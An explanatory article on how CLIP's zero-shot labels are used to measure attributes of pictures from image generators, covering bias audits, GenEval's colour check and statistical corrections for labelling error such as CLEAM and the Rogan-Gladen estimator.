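# CLIP zero-shot labels as a measuring instrument for image generators, and how far they can be trusted

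## How CLIP gives an image a label

Researchers who study text-to-image generators, which turn written prompts into pictures, often need to know one attribute of thousands of pictures, such as the colour of a car, the scene behind it or the apparent gender of a person. Having people label every picture is slow, so they commonly use a second model instead. This is often CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 and which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The researcher writes a short list of captions, one for each value of the attribute, and uses the caption with the highest score as the picture's label. This is called a zero-shot label because nobody has trained CLIP on labelled examples of the task.

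### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, an ordered list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly.

The comparison is cosine similarity. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $t$ it is

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

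The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. CLIP's vectors have several hundred entries, but the calculation is the same with two. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

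The score is meaningful because of how CLIP was trained. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million images paired with text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text. A batch of four pairs gives sixteen similarities, four of which belong to true pairs. The training procedure treats each image as a multiple-choice question in which the options are the texts in the batch and the correct answer is the text that came with the image. It does the same for each text, with the images as options, and adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher and mismatched pairs lower.

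*Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that CLIP's only supervision is which text came with which image. Nobody marked cars as red or people as male, so whatever CLIP's vectors encode about colour or gender comes from how people happened to mention these things in captions.

CLIP's raw similarities lie close together. In *CLIPScore*, a method for grading captions with CLIP, Hessel and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative similarity, and a footnote of theirs, quoted in *Faster Diffusion* (2023), gives the usual range as roughly 0 to 0.4. CLIP therefore multiplies each similarity by a scale factor before comparing them. It learns this factor during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, which is the value in the models OpenAI released.

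### From scores to a label

Labelling reuses the multiple-choice question from training, with the researcher's own captions in place of the batch.

1. The researcher writes the candidate captions. For the background of generated car pictures, Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, offered CLIP a car in a city, a car on a road and a car in a field.
2. The text encoder turns each caption into a vector. This happens once, and the same vectors then serve for every picture.
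3. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector.
4. A program computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each caption and returns the caption with the highest.

If $s_i$ is the image's similarity to caption $i$, the label is $\arg\max_i s_i$. The rule has not changed since 2021, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) states it in the same form. Some papers, including Li and Chen's, use the largest dot product instead, which gives the same label as long as all the text vectors have length one.

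Suppose a picture of a car scores 0.262 for "a car in a city", 0.255 for "a car on a road" and 0.241 for "a car in a field". (The numbers are invented, but typical in size.) To turn scores into shares that add up to one, CLIP applies the softmax function to the scaled similarities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{100 s_i}}{\sum_j e^{100 s_j}}$$

The shares are about 62, 31 and 8 per cent, which add up to 101 because of rounding. Without the factor of 100, they would be 34, 33 and 33 per cent. The record contains only the label, "city".

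In the demonstration on the code page of OpenAI's *CLIP*, the picture is a diagram, the captions are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and their shares are 99.3, 0.4 and 0.3 per cent. The margin, meaning the gap in similarity between the best and second-best captions, is about 0.055, roughly eight times the 0.007 in the car example. A file of labels does not record this difference, but a researcher can keep it by saving the similarities as well.

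CLIP always picks the caption with the highest similarity, so every picture gets a label, even one with no car in it. The softmax shares don't reveal a poor fit, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. An empty street that scored 0.150, 0.143 and 0.129 would get the same 62, 31 and 8 per cent as the car above, although all three captions fit it much worse. The 62 per cent therefore only compares the three captions with one another and is not the probability that the label is right.

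Adding a caption such as "something else" does not really fix this, because CLIP has no output that means "none of these". The new phrase gets a vector like any other, and a picture without a car gets that label only if it happens to lie closest to that phrase. The extra caption can take pictures from the other captions, but it cannot move a picture from "city" to "road", because each caption's similarity is computed separately. The alternative is to leave some pictures unlabelled. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen, 2021) did this, using CLIP and phrases such as "blond hair" to annotate only part of a set of images.

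The procedure involves no randomness, so the same picture with the same captions should get the same label every time. OpenAI mentions tiny numerical differences between computing devices, but these could change the label only when the margin is almost zero. The lack of randomness makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means that labelling a picture repeatedly and taking a majority vote won't correct a wrong label.

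### Prompt templates

The label CLIP gives an image can depend on how the captions are worded. CLIP's training texts were mostly longer than a single word, so a bare class name such as "crane" makes a poor caption. The usual remedy is to put the class name in a prompt template, which *CHiLS* (2023) defines as any caption-like phrase with a place for a class name. The standard template is "A photo of a {label}." Radford and colleagues found that this template alone raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into a thousand object classes.

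Averaging over 80 templates raised accuracy by another 3.5 points. For each class, the researcher fills in every template ("a photo of a big crane", "a drawing of a crane" and so on), runs the results through the text encoder and averages the vectors. The average replaces the single caption's vector, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. Averaging adds very little computation, since the text vectors need computing only once, and it makes the label depend less on the wording of one caption.

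The label still depends on how the captions are worded. Attribute labels leave more room for choice than object labels do, because an attribute has no single obvious name. To label the apparent gender of people in generated portraits, Li and Chen added ", male" or ", female" to the prompt, but somebody else might write "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". Each pair of captions gives a different pair of vectors, so an image with a small margin can change label when the captions change. The gains on ImageNet were measured on telling objects apart in photographs, so they do not establish which wording is best for the colour of a generated car.

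### Accuracy and the confusion matrix

To measure how often the labels are wrong, a researcher needs a sample of pictures whose true attribute values are known, normally because people have looked at them. The simplest measure is overall accuracy, the share of pictures labelled correctly. *Diversity is Definitely Needed* (Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 76.2 per cent. A single figure like this doesn't show how the errors are distributed across classes.

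Accuracy per class is the share of pictures with a given true value that CLIP labels correctly. A confusion matrix also shows which wrong labels the other pictures get. Here is one with invented numbers for a set of cars that are either bright or pale.

| True value | Label "bright" | Label "pale" |
|---|---|---|
| Bright car | 95% | 5% |
| Pale car | 20% | 80% |

Each row adds up to 100 per cent. The diagonal shows the accuracy for each class, 95 per cent for bright cars and 80 per cent for pale ones, and the other two cells show the errors. CLIP labels 20 per cent of pale cars as bright, four times the rate at which it labels bright cars as pale.

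Overall accuracy depends on the mix of pictures as well as the matrix. It is 87.5 per cent if half the cars are bright, 93.5 per cent if nine in ten are, and 81.5 per cent if only one in ten is, although CLIP's error rates for each kind of car stay the same. So an accuracy figure from one set of pictures does not carry over to a set with a different mix, even when the matrix does.

### Noise, regeneration and the agreement curve

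Some of the studies that rely on CLIP labels ask at what point in the making of a picture the generator settles an attribute. Their generators are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from training images and add a little random noise to them at each of 1,000 steps, until nothing but noise remains. They train a network to predict, from a noisy image and the number of the step, the noise that the image contains. To make a new picture, a program draws pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000 to step 1. At each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise and, except at the very last, adds a small amount of fresh noise. Large features appear early in this process and fine details last. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, does the same on a compressed version of the picture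 and lets the prompt steer every step. As Shipard and colleagues describe it, the user sets the number of steps, a guidance scale that trades variety for closeness to the prompt, and a seed, which fixes the starting noise. (In the version they used, 1.4, the network that reads the prompt is itself a CLIP text encoder.)

The same process can begin from a finished picture. Ho and colleagues showed how to add the noise of many steps in a single calculation. The noisy image at step $t$ is $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. With their settings, the picture's weight at step 500 is about 0.28 and the noise's weight is 0.96. The noise-and-regenerate test adds noise up to a chosen step and then lets the model remove it, which gives a new picture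 that resembles the original to some degree. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, used this as an editing tool; with no noise the input is unchanged, and with full noise the result is a random sample. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, call the same operation a forward-backward experiment. A different test saves the half-finished state from the original run and restarts the denoising from there. Li and Chen prefer to add new noise, because this needs no record of the original run and still gives varied results when the denoising itself involves no randomness. They expect the two tests to locate the change at somewhat different steps, so curves from the two are not directly comparable.

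An agreement curve summarises many such tests. The researcher generates a few hundred pictures, labels each with CLIP, adds noise up to step $t$, regenerates, and labels the new pictures with the same captions. The share of pictures whose label stays the same is the agreement at $t$, and plotting it for a range of steps gives the curve. At zero noise the agreement is 100 per cent even if CLIP's labels are wrong, because an unchanged picture gets the same label. At full noise it falls to chance agreement, which is how often the labels would match if the two pictures were unrelated. Where the curve drops steeply within a narrow range of steps, Li and Chen call that range a critical window and interpret it as the period in which the model determines the attribute. Both labels in every comparison come from CLIP, and the curve includes no human judgement of the pictures.

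## The case for using CLIP's labels as they come

Li and Chen used CLIP's labels without correcting them, mainly for a practical reason. Earlier studies of critical windows used small diffusion models trained on datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). These datasets were already labelled, so researchers could train an ordinary classifier on them and use it to sort the generated images. Stable Diffusion draws more or less whatever a prompt describes, and no labelled dataset covers everything someone might ask about its images. Li and Chen argue that labelling enough data for the classifier approach "seems impractical", while CLIP can label images with any new caption.

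For their car experiment, Li and Chen looked through generated pictures of cars, chose background, colour and size as the attributes, and wrote three captions for each. A trained classifier would have needed labelled examples for all three attributes, and adding weather would have required more. With CLIP, a researcher can add an attribute by writing another short list of captions. Georgiev and colleagues, whose experiments came earlier, also used CLIP, in their case for Stable Diffusion 2.1, though they trained classifiers for the small models.

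Sclocchi and colleagues avoided labels by comparing the activations that the original and regenerated pictures produced inside an image classifier. This measures how similar the pictures are but doesn't describe what changed, such as the background going from a road to a field. Li and Chen doubt that this helps practitioners unless the activations correspond to concepts that people recognise.

The argument is about feasibility and doesn't show that the labels are right. It is also stronger for some attributes than for others. Nobody offers a ready-made classifier for the background of a generated car, but for apparent gender there is FairFace, which its developers trained on labelled faces. Even for gender, FairFace has little advantage in accuracy. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two people label 6,000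 pictures from three generators. Where they could tell the gender, CLIP was right 95.5 per cent of the time and FairFace 95.8 per cent.

### Cost, repeatability and open weights

Human labels cost money, though how much depends on the question. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) paid $3,600 for 6,000 annotations, or 60 cents each, for *GENEVAL*, a benchmark for image generators. Five people annotated each picture, so labeling a picture cost $3. If Li and Chen regenerated their 250 cars at fifteen noise levels, one for every ten steps in the range they plotted, they would have 4,000 pictures including the originals. Labeling them all at the same rate would cost $12,000.

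That estimate is probably too high, because GenEval's annotators spent a minute or two on each picture, answering several questions about it. Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, paid about $60 in total for simpler judgements that took a few seconds each. They still cited a limited budget, and had people rate pictures for only five of their 33 professions and objects, while CLIP labelled the whole set.

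Because CLIP encodes pictures and captions separately, a researcher can save each picture's vector and compare it with new captions later. Labeling the pictures for each additional attribute then takes a few text encodings and almost no other computation, whereas human annotators would have to look at every picture again.

CLIP also gives the same labels when somebody repeats the procedure, whereas a second panel of people would give somewhat different ones. Pairs of GenEval's annotators agreed 88 per cent of the time on whether a picture was correct. Because OpenAI released CLIP's weights, another laboratory can run the same model on the same pictures, which it couldn't do if the labels came from a service that a company had since changed or withdrawn. The version of CLIP in GenEval has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it.

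### Gender audits of image generators

The practice became common early in audits of gender bias, which measure, for example, how many of the people a generator draws for "a photo of a lawyer" look like men. These audits need many pictures because they estimate a separate proportion for every profession. *DALL-Eval* (2022) combined 83 professions with "a man", "a woman" and "a person", and added three prompts without a profession. With nine pictures for each of the 252 prompts, it used 2,268 pictures per generator. Automatic detectors assigned the gender and skin tone, and people checked how reliable the detectors were.

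Bansal and colleagues tested whether a generator draws a more even mix of people when the prompt contains a phrase such as "irrespective of their gender". They first removed any picture closer to "a photo of an object" than to "a photo of a person". CLIP then chose among three captions, "a photo of a person who looks like a man", the same caption with "a woman", and "a photo of a person with an uncertain gender". They compared CLIP's labels with human labels on a subset of the pictures. CLIP agreed with people on 78 to 85 per cent of gender labels but only 67 to 78 per cent of skin colour labels, so they used CLIP for gender and human annotators for skin colour.

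Those are not high figures for a choice between two or three options. Whether that matters depends on the result the labels are used to support. Bansal and colleagues scored each generator from 0, if every profession has equal numbers of men and women, to 1, if every profession has only one gender. For Stable Diffusion, the added phrase lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.71 by CLIP's labels and from 0.82 to 0.68 by people's. For an older generator, minDALL-E, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.43 by CLIP's labels but rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.56, by people's. The two sets of labels cover different pictures (25 professions for CLIP, two for people), so the disagreement may come from the choice of professions. Still, the human labels confirm the finding only for Stable Diffusion.

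The following year, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's gender labels in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, or HEIM, a benchmark that compared 26 generators on twelve aspects, including bias. They describe gender bias as "measured by detecting the gender of each image using CLIP", whereas for skin tone they measured skin-coloured pixels. On gender, minDALL-E scored as less biased than every other generator, while DALL-E 2 scored as less biased than only about one in ten. Lyu and colleagues report that HEIM's bias measurements used over 5,000 pictures, and remark that labelling them by hand would have been challenging.

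Lee and colleagues did pay people to rate other things for HEIM, such as realism and how well a picture fits its prompt. The three correlations they report between these ratings and the automatic scores were only 0.39 to 0.59, and they concluded that human ratings are important for evaluating generators. None of the three concerns gender, for which HEIM lists only an automatic measurement, so the correlations don't show how good the gender labels were.

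By 2024 the method was common. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and lists eight that used CLIP's zero-shot labels for the demographics of people in generated pictures, three that used FairFace and seven that used human labels. Some papers used more than one of these methods. Most of the papers allow only two genders, and all these methods judge how a person looks, which is not the same as gender identity. Human labels share that limitation, so it is not a reason to prefer them to CLIP's.

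### How GenEval checks a colour

GenEval used CLIP more carefully than the audits did. It tests whether a generator draws what the prompt asks for, including the right number of objects in the right positions and colours, and it uses CLIP only for the colours. For the prompt "a photo of a red bicycle", the check works as follows.

1. The generator makes four pictures from the prompt.
2. An object detector searches each picture for a bicycle. The detector, Mask2Former, learned 80 kinds of object from a large collection of labelled photographs. It returns a box around the bicycle and a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to it. If it finds no bicycle, the picture fails.
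3. A program crops the picture to the box and turns every pixel outside the mask grey.
4. CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP, compares the result with captions for ten colours: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, brown, black and white. Each colour has three captions, such as "a photo of a red bicycle", "a photo of a red-colored bicycle" and "a photo of a red object", and the program averages their vectors.
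5. The colour with the highest cosine similarity becomes the label. The picture passes if that colour is red.

Grey is missing from the list because grey objects tend to look nearly black or nearly white, which would make the prompts ambiguous. Leaving it out also prevents CLIP from mistaking the grey background for the object's colour. The mask sometimes includes what shows through holes in an object, which can make the colour label wrong.

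The human study covered 1,200 pictures: 400 generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, 400 generated by IF-XL, and 400 existing images retrieved from the web collection LAION-5B. Five people annotated each picture, for a total of 6,000 annotations. GenEval agreed with the annotators on whether a picture was correct 83 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88 per cent of the time. All five annotators agreed on 860 of the pictures, and on those GenEval matched them 91 per cent of the time. So some of GenEval's disagreement with people comes from pictures on which people also disagree.

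The 83 per cent covers six tasks, and CLIP labels colours in only two of them. In the "colours" task, where the prompt names one coloured object, agreement was 81 per cent, against 85 per cent between annotators. In the "attribute binding" task, where the prompt names two objects in different colours, it was 80 per cent, again against 85.

Percentages like these can flatter a judge. If most pictures are correct, two judges who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

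$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. For the colours task, GenEval's 81 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.45, which implies chance agreement of about 65 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues also measured kappa with the cropping and the grey background switched off, separately and together.

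| What CLIP receives | Colours | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Cropped picture | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Grey background, no cropping | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Cropped, with grey background | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.55 | 0.65 |

In the attribute binding column, CLIP's answers matched people's no more often than they would by chance when it was given the whole picture, presumably because one vector has to describe both objects and the caption does little to single out either. Hiding everything except the object raised kappa to 0.49. Most of that gain came from the grey background, and cropping added only a little.

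This is good evidence for labels made the way GenEval makes them, but weaker evidence for the more common practice of giving CLIP the whole picture, as Li and Chen did. They also used a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, which agreed with people less well when Ghosh and colleagues tried it in the colour step. Li and Chen's pictures contain a single car, so the 0.01 is not a fair guide, but the 0.32 might be.

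The study also can't show which colours CLIP confuses. Suppose the prompt asks for a red bicycle, the generator draws a blue one, and CLIP calls it purple. The picture fails the check, people fail it too, and this counts as agreement even though CLIP's label is wrong. This doesn't matter for checking whether pictures match their prompts. But a researcher who wants to know how many of the bicycles are purple needs the confusion matrix, which pass-or-fail agreement doesn't provide.

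The human studies by Ghosh and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues used generators from 2023 or earlier, and GenEval's agreement with people has since fallen on newer generators. At the time, though, a researcher could get labels for almost no money that agreed with people to within about five points of people's agreement with each other.

### Whether the errors average out

Users of automatic labels don't usually claim that every label is right. Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan acknowledge that *GELDA*, their tool for proposing attributes and labelling them with models similar to CLIP, gives up some accuracy for flexibility and automation. They recommend it for a coarse first analysis and tell users to inspect the labelled pictures. The usual defence is slightly stronger. It is that errors are few, and that errors in opposite directions roughly cancel because the result is a proportion over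 hundreds or thousands of pictures.

Whether they do is a matter of arithmetic. Let $\pi$ be the true share of men in a set of pictures, $a$ the fraction of men whom CLIP labels as women, and $b$ the fraction of women whom it labels as men. The share of pictures with the label "man" is then

$$m = \pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)\,b$$

The mistakes cancel exactly when $\pi a = (1-\pi) b$, meaning that CLIP mislabels as many men as women. Equal error rates make the mistakes cancel only if the pictures show equal numbers of men and women. If CLIP mislabels 5 per cent of each and the true share of men is 90 per cent, the measured share is 86 per cent. Using more pictures reduces the random variation around 86 per cent but doesn't bring the measurement closer to 90.

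Equal error rates preserve the order of the results. If $a$ and $b$ both equal $e$, every imbalance between men and women is multiplied by $1-2e$, so the more lopsided of two professions still looks more lopsided. Unequal rates can change the order. Lyu and colleagues found that CLIP labelled 97.45 per cent of men correctly but only 90.15 per cent of women. Putting their error rates into the formula gives the following.

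| True share of men | Share labelled "man" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 72% | 73% |
| 90% | 89% |

The third row is the mix that Lyu and colleagues found among the pictures with a clear gender. The defence works very well there. CLIP mislabels men less often than women, but there are more men, so the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. In a profession where nine in ten of the people are women, the same error rates nearly double the measured share of men. A profession with 10 per cent men and one with 90 per cent are equally lopsided, but CLIP's labels make the first look much more balanced.

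The other assumption is that the errors have nothing to do with what the researcher is comparing. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two generators, the measured difference between them is

$$m_1 - m_2 = (1-a-b)(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

The measured difference is too small but has the right sign, even if $a$ and $b$ are unequal, provided they add up to less than one. This is the best defence of using the labels as they come, and it is a strong one when differences are large. GenEval's overall scores are an example, although they include the detector's mistakes as well as CLIP's. Annotators passed 42 per cent of the retrieved images, 57 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures and 72 per cent of IF-XL's. GenEval passed 35, 50 and 61 per cent, which are all too low but in the right order.

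If the error rates differ between generators, the labels can show a difference that doesn't exist. For example, two generators might both draw equal numbers of men and women, while CLIP mislabels 2.5 per cent of the men from each, 5 per cent of the women from the first and 15 per cent of the women from the second. The measured shares of women would then be 49 and 44 per cent. With a few thousand pictures from each generator, that gap would be statistically significant. The same problem can arise when comparing two prompts, or lightly and heavily noised pictures on an agreement curve.

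Lyu and colleagues found a case where CLIP's labels did change the order. They scored each generator's bias from 0 to 1, much as Bansal and colleagues did. By the human labels, Stable Diffusion XL was the most biased at 0.752, followed by Stable Diffusion 3 at 0.730. CLIP's labels gave 0.686 and 0.701, which reversed the order. The true gap was small, and CLIP correctly put the third generator, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, last. Part of the error also comes from pictures that CLIP labelled even though people could not make out a gender. But audits publish rankings like this, often with gaps as narrow. To find out whether the error rates are the same on both sides of a comparison, a researcher needs some hand-labelled pictures from each side.

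## The case for correcting and filtering CLIP's labels

A hand-labelled sample can show what CLIP's error rates are, as well as whether they match on both sides of a comparison. Researchers can then use these rates to estimate the true totals from CLIP's totals, without correcting individual labels. Those who take this approach also discard pictures whose attribute nobody could identify.

### Working back from the labels

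Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) worked out this correction for image generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. They call it CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement) and apply it to attributes with two values, such as apparent gender. It uses three quantities: the share $m$ of pictures that CLIP labels "female", and the fractions $a_0$ of women and $a_1$ of men whom CLIP labels correctly.

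Let $p$ be the true share of women. With women in place of men, the previous section's formula for the labelled share becomes

$$m = p\,a_0 + (1-p)(1-a_1)$$

Collecting the terms that contain $p$ gives $m = p\,[a_0-(1-a_1)] + (1-a_1)$, and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{m-(1-a_1)}{a_0-(1-a_1)}$$

The numerator subtracts the "female" labels that CLIP would produce even if every picture showed a man. The denominator is how often CLIP labels women "female" minus how often it labels men "female". CLIP's errors shrink real differences by this factor, and dividing by it restores them.

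If nine in ten of the people pictured in a profession are women, CLIP would label 81.4 per cent of the pictures "female" at the error rates Lyu and colleagues measured. The correction gives (0.814 − 0.0255) / (0.9015 − 0.0255), which is 0.90.

For the uncertainty, Teo and colleagues label 30 batches of 400 pictures. They use the average of the 30 shares as $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the shares to build a 95 per cent interval:

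$$\frac{m \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{30}\;-\;(1-a_1)}{a_0-(1-a_1)}$$

This interval covers only the variation between batches. It leaves out the error in $a_0$ and $a_1$, which are also estimated from a limited number of pictures.

### The test on Stable Diffusion

To test the correction, Teo and colleagues needed a set of pictures with known gender shares. They generated about 2,000 with Stable Diffusion, from prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and ended in one of four neutral phrases. Each picture got the majority label from four online workers, who all agreed on 99 per cent of the pictures. The researchers dropped the 1 per cent whose gender the workers could not identify. They then had CLIP choose between "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male" for each picture, using the same small version of CLIP that Li and Chen used.

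Teo and colleagues took the error rates from a different set of pictures, the celebrity portraits of CelebA-HQ, which come with gender labels. CLIP labelled 99.8 per cent of the women and 97.5 per cent of the men in that set correctly, an average of 98.7 per cent. The last column below shows the formula's results with those two rates, and the column before it shows the results Teo and colleagues published.

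| End of the prompt | Women, by hand labels | Women, by CLIP's labels | Corrected, as printed | Corrected, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 54.6% |

CLIP's labels overstated the share of women for every prompt, by between 1.49 and 9.14 per cent of its true value. After the correction, the largest relative error was 1.77 per cent. The overstatement is greatest where women are rarest, because most of the pictures then show men and CLIP labels 2.5 per cent of those men as women. In absolute terms, the uncorrected labels were off by less than two percentage points even for the prompt "an individual".

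The printed figures don't quite follow from the printed error rates. For the prompt "an individual", the formula gives (0.203 − 0.025) / (0.998 − 0.025) = 0.183, but Teo and colleagues print 0.187, and they repeat the same rates and result in the supplement. They also list the rates that CLIP achieved on the generated pictures themselves, and for this prompt those rates, 1.000 and 0.980, do give 0.187. Changing only the rate for men, from 0.975 to 0.980, reproduces three of the four printed results. Teo and colleagues most likely computed the table with slightly different rates from the ones they printed, but they don't say so.

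The discrepancy has little effect on the conclusion. With the printed rates, the largest error is still 1.77 per cent and the average is about 1.2 per cent, compared with 5.75 per cent for the uncorrected labels. The recomputed column is also the fairer test, because its rates come entirely from other pictures. Rates measured on the test pictures would recover the true share automatically.

The intervals need more caution. For the prompt "an individual", Teo and colleagues report 18.2 to 19.2 per cent. If the four prompts had equal numbers of pictures, each had about 500, so 30 random batches of 400 reuse each picture about 24 times. The interval therefore shows how well the method recovers the share in that collection. The share Stable Diffusion would produce in the long run is less certain, since 500 pictures can estimate a share of this size only to within about 3.4 points either way.

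The correction matters more when the classifier is worse. For StyleGAN2, a generator that draws faces without a prompt, hand labels put the share of women at 64.2 per cent. An older image classifier, right on 80.1 per cent of women and 91.9 per cent of men, labelled only 53.2 per cent of the faces as women. The paper's table gives a corrected figure of 63.6 per cent, though applying the correction to its printed accuracy rates gives 62.6. In a harder test, Teo and colleagues mixed real photographs so that 90 per cent showed people marked as young. Their classifier labelled only 69.0 per cent as young, which the correction raised to 90.5. The correction didn't help when the true split was even and the two error rates were nearly equal. For gender, the raw labels gave 50.1 per cent and the corrected ones 50.2.

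Teo and colleagues argue that errors of this size cast doubt on published comparisons, because some methods for reducing bias had reported improvements of less than 1 per cent. This goes too far if the error rates are the same before and after a method is applied, because the errors then shrink the measured difference without reversing it. Their re-analysis of one such method is consistent with this, since the majority gender's share fell by almost the same amount with the raw labels (from 72.7 to 68.0 per cent) as with the corrected ones (from 73.8 to 69.0 per cent).

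Teo and colleagues also compared CLEAM with black-box shift estimation, an earlier method for classifiers applied to a new mix of classes. It uses a confusion matrix from labelled validation pictures to estimate how much more or less common each class has become. On the two face generators, the earlier method left errors of 2.0 to 4.3 per cent, against 0.3 to 1.4 per cent for CLEAM. The gap is surprising because the two methods solve the same equations. Multiplying each class's estimated change by its share of the validation pictures gives the same $p$ as the formula above. Teo and colleagues instead put the estimated changes into their formula in place of the accuracies. That step probably caused the gap, so the result isn't strong evidence against the earlier method.

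### The same formula in disease screening

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. For a screening test, $a_0$ is the sensitivity (the fraction of sick people it detects), $a_1$ is the specificity (the fraction of healthy people it clears), and the denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

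Their version includes the uncertainty that CLEAM's interval leaves out. With $n$ machine-labelled pictures and hand labels for $n_0$ women and $n_1$ men, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+\dfrac{p^2\,a_0(1-a_0)}{n_0}+\dfrac{(1-p)^2\,a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1}}{(a_0+a_1-1)^2}$$

Labelling more pictures with CLIP shrinks only the first term in the numerator. The other two depend on the number of hand labels, and a poor classifier makes the denominator small, which inflates all three terms.

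Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example where most of the uncertainty comes from the validation data, which play the role of hand labels. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4 per cent, but its standard error is 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10 per cent. About four-fifths of the variance of the corrected estimate comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

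The formula can also give impossible answers. If CLIP labels 2 per cent of a set "female" but normally gives that label to 2.5 per cent of men, the estimated share of women is negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that this happens often in disease surveys. It would also happen in audits of image generators, because 95 of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator that Lyu and colleagues examined produced only men. A negative estimate means either that the true share is close to zero or that the error rates are wrong for those pictures, and the formula can't show which.

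The usual intervals also have weaknesses. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, most treat sensitivity and specificity as known, and Rogan and Gladen's interval, which doesn't, performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

### How many pictures to label by hand

Language-model researchers have recently taken up the same correction, because they often use one model to grade another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; not the HEIM group) makes the case for it with a simulated judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and rejects 70 per cent of incorrect ones. The researchers had it grade 1,000 answers and estimated its error rates from 200 hand-labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, the usual 95 per cent interval around the raw score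 almost never contained the true score, except at a few values. An improved version of the Rogan-Gladen interval contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also report that about 200 hand labels can bring the interval's length below 0.1. But their example is favourable, because the judge accepts 30 per cent of the answers, exactly the share it would accept if all of them were wrong. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the interval can extend only upwards. If half the answers were correct, the same 200 labels would give a length of about 0.18.

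Someone with 200 hand labels could also ignore the machine and report the share among those 200. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction does better, assuming that the machine can label an unlimited number of further examples. If the machine is equally accurate on both classes, its accuracy must be above about 85 per cent, and the true share must not be too close to zero or one. None of the seven language models they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of answers, met the condition.

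Using a small set of hand labels to correct CLIP's gender labels usually gives a more precise estimate than using the hand labels alone. With the error rates from Lyu and colleagues and the 27 per cent of women in their readable pictures, 200 hand labels alone would estimate the share of women to within about 6 percentage points. Using the same 200 labels to correct CLIP's labels for a very large set would estimate it to within about 3, which is as precise as labelling more than three times as many pictures by hand. The advantage disappears when fewer than about 4 per cent of the people are women, because the uncertainty about how many men CLIP mislabels is then larger than the uncertainty of a direct count.

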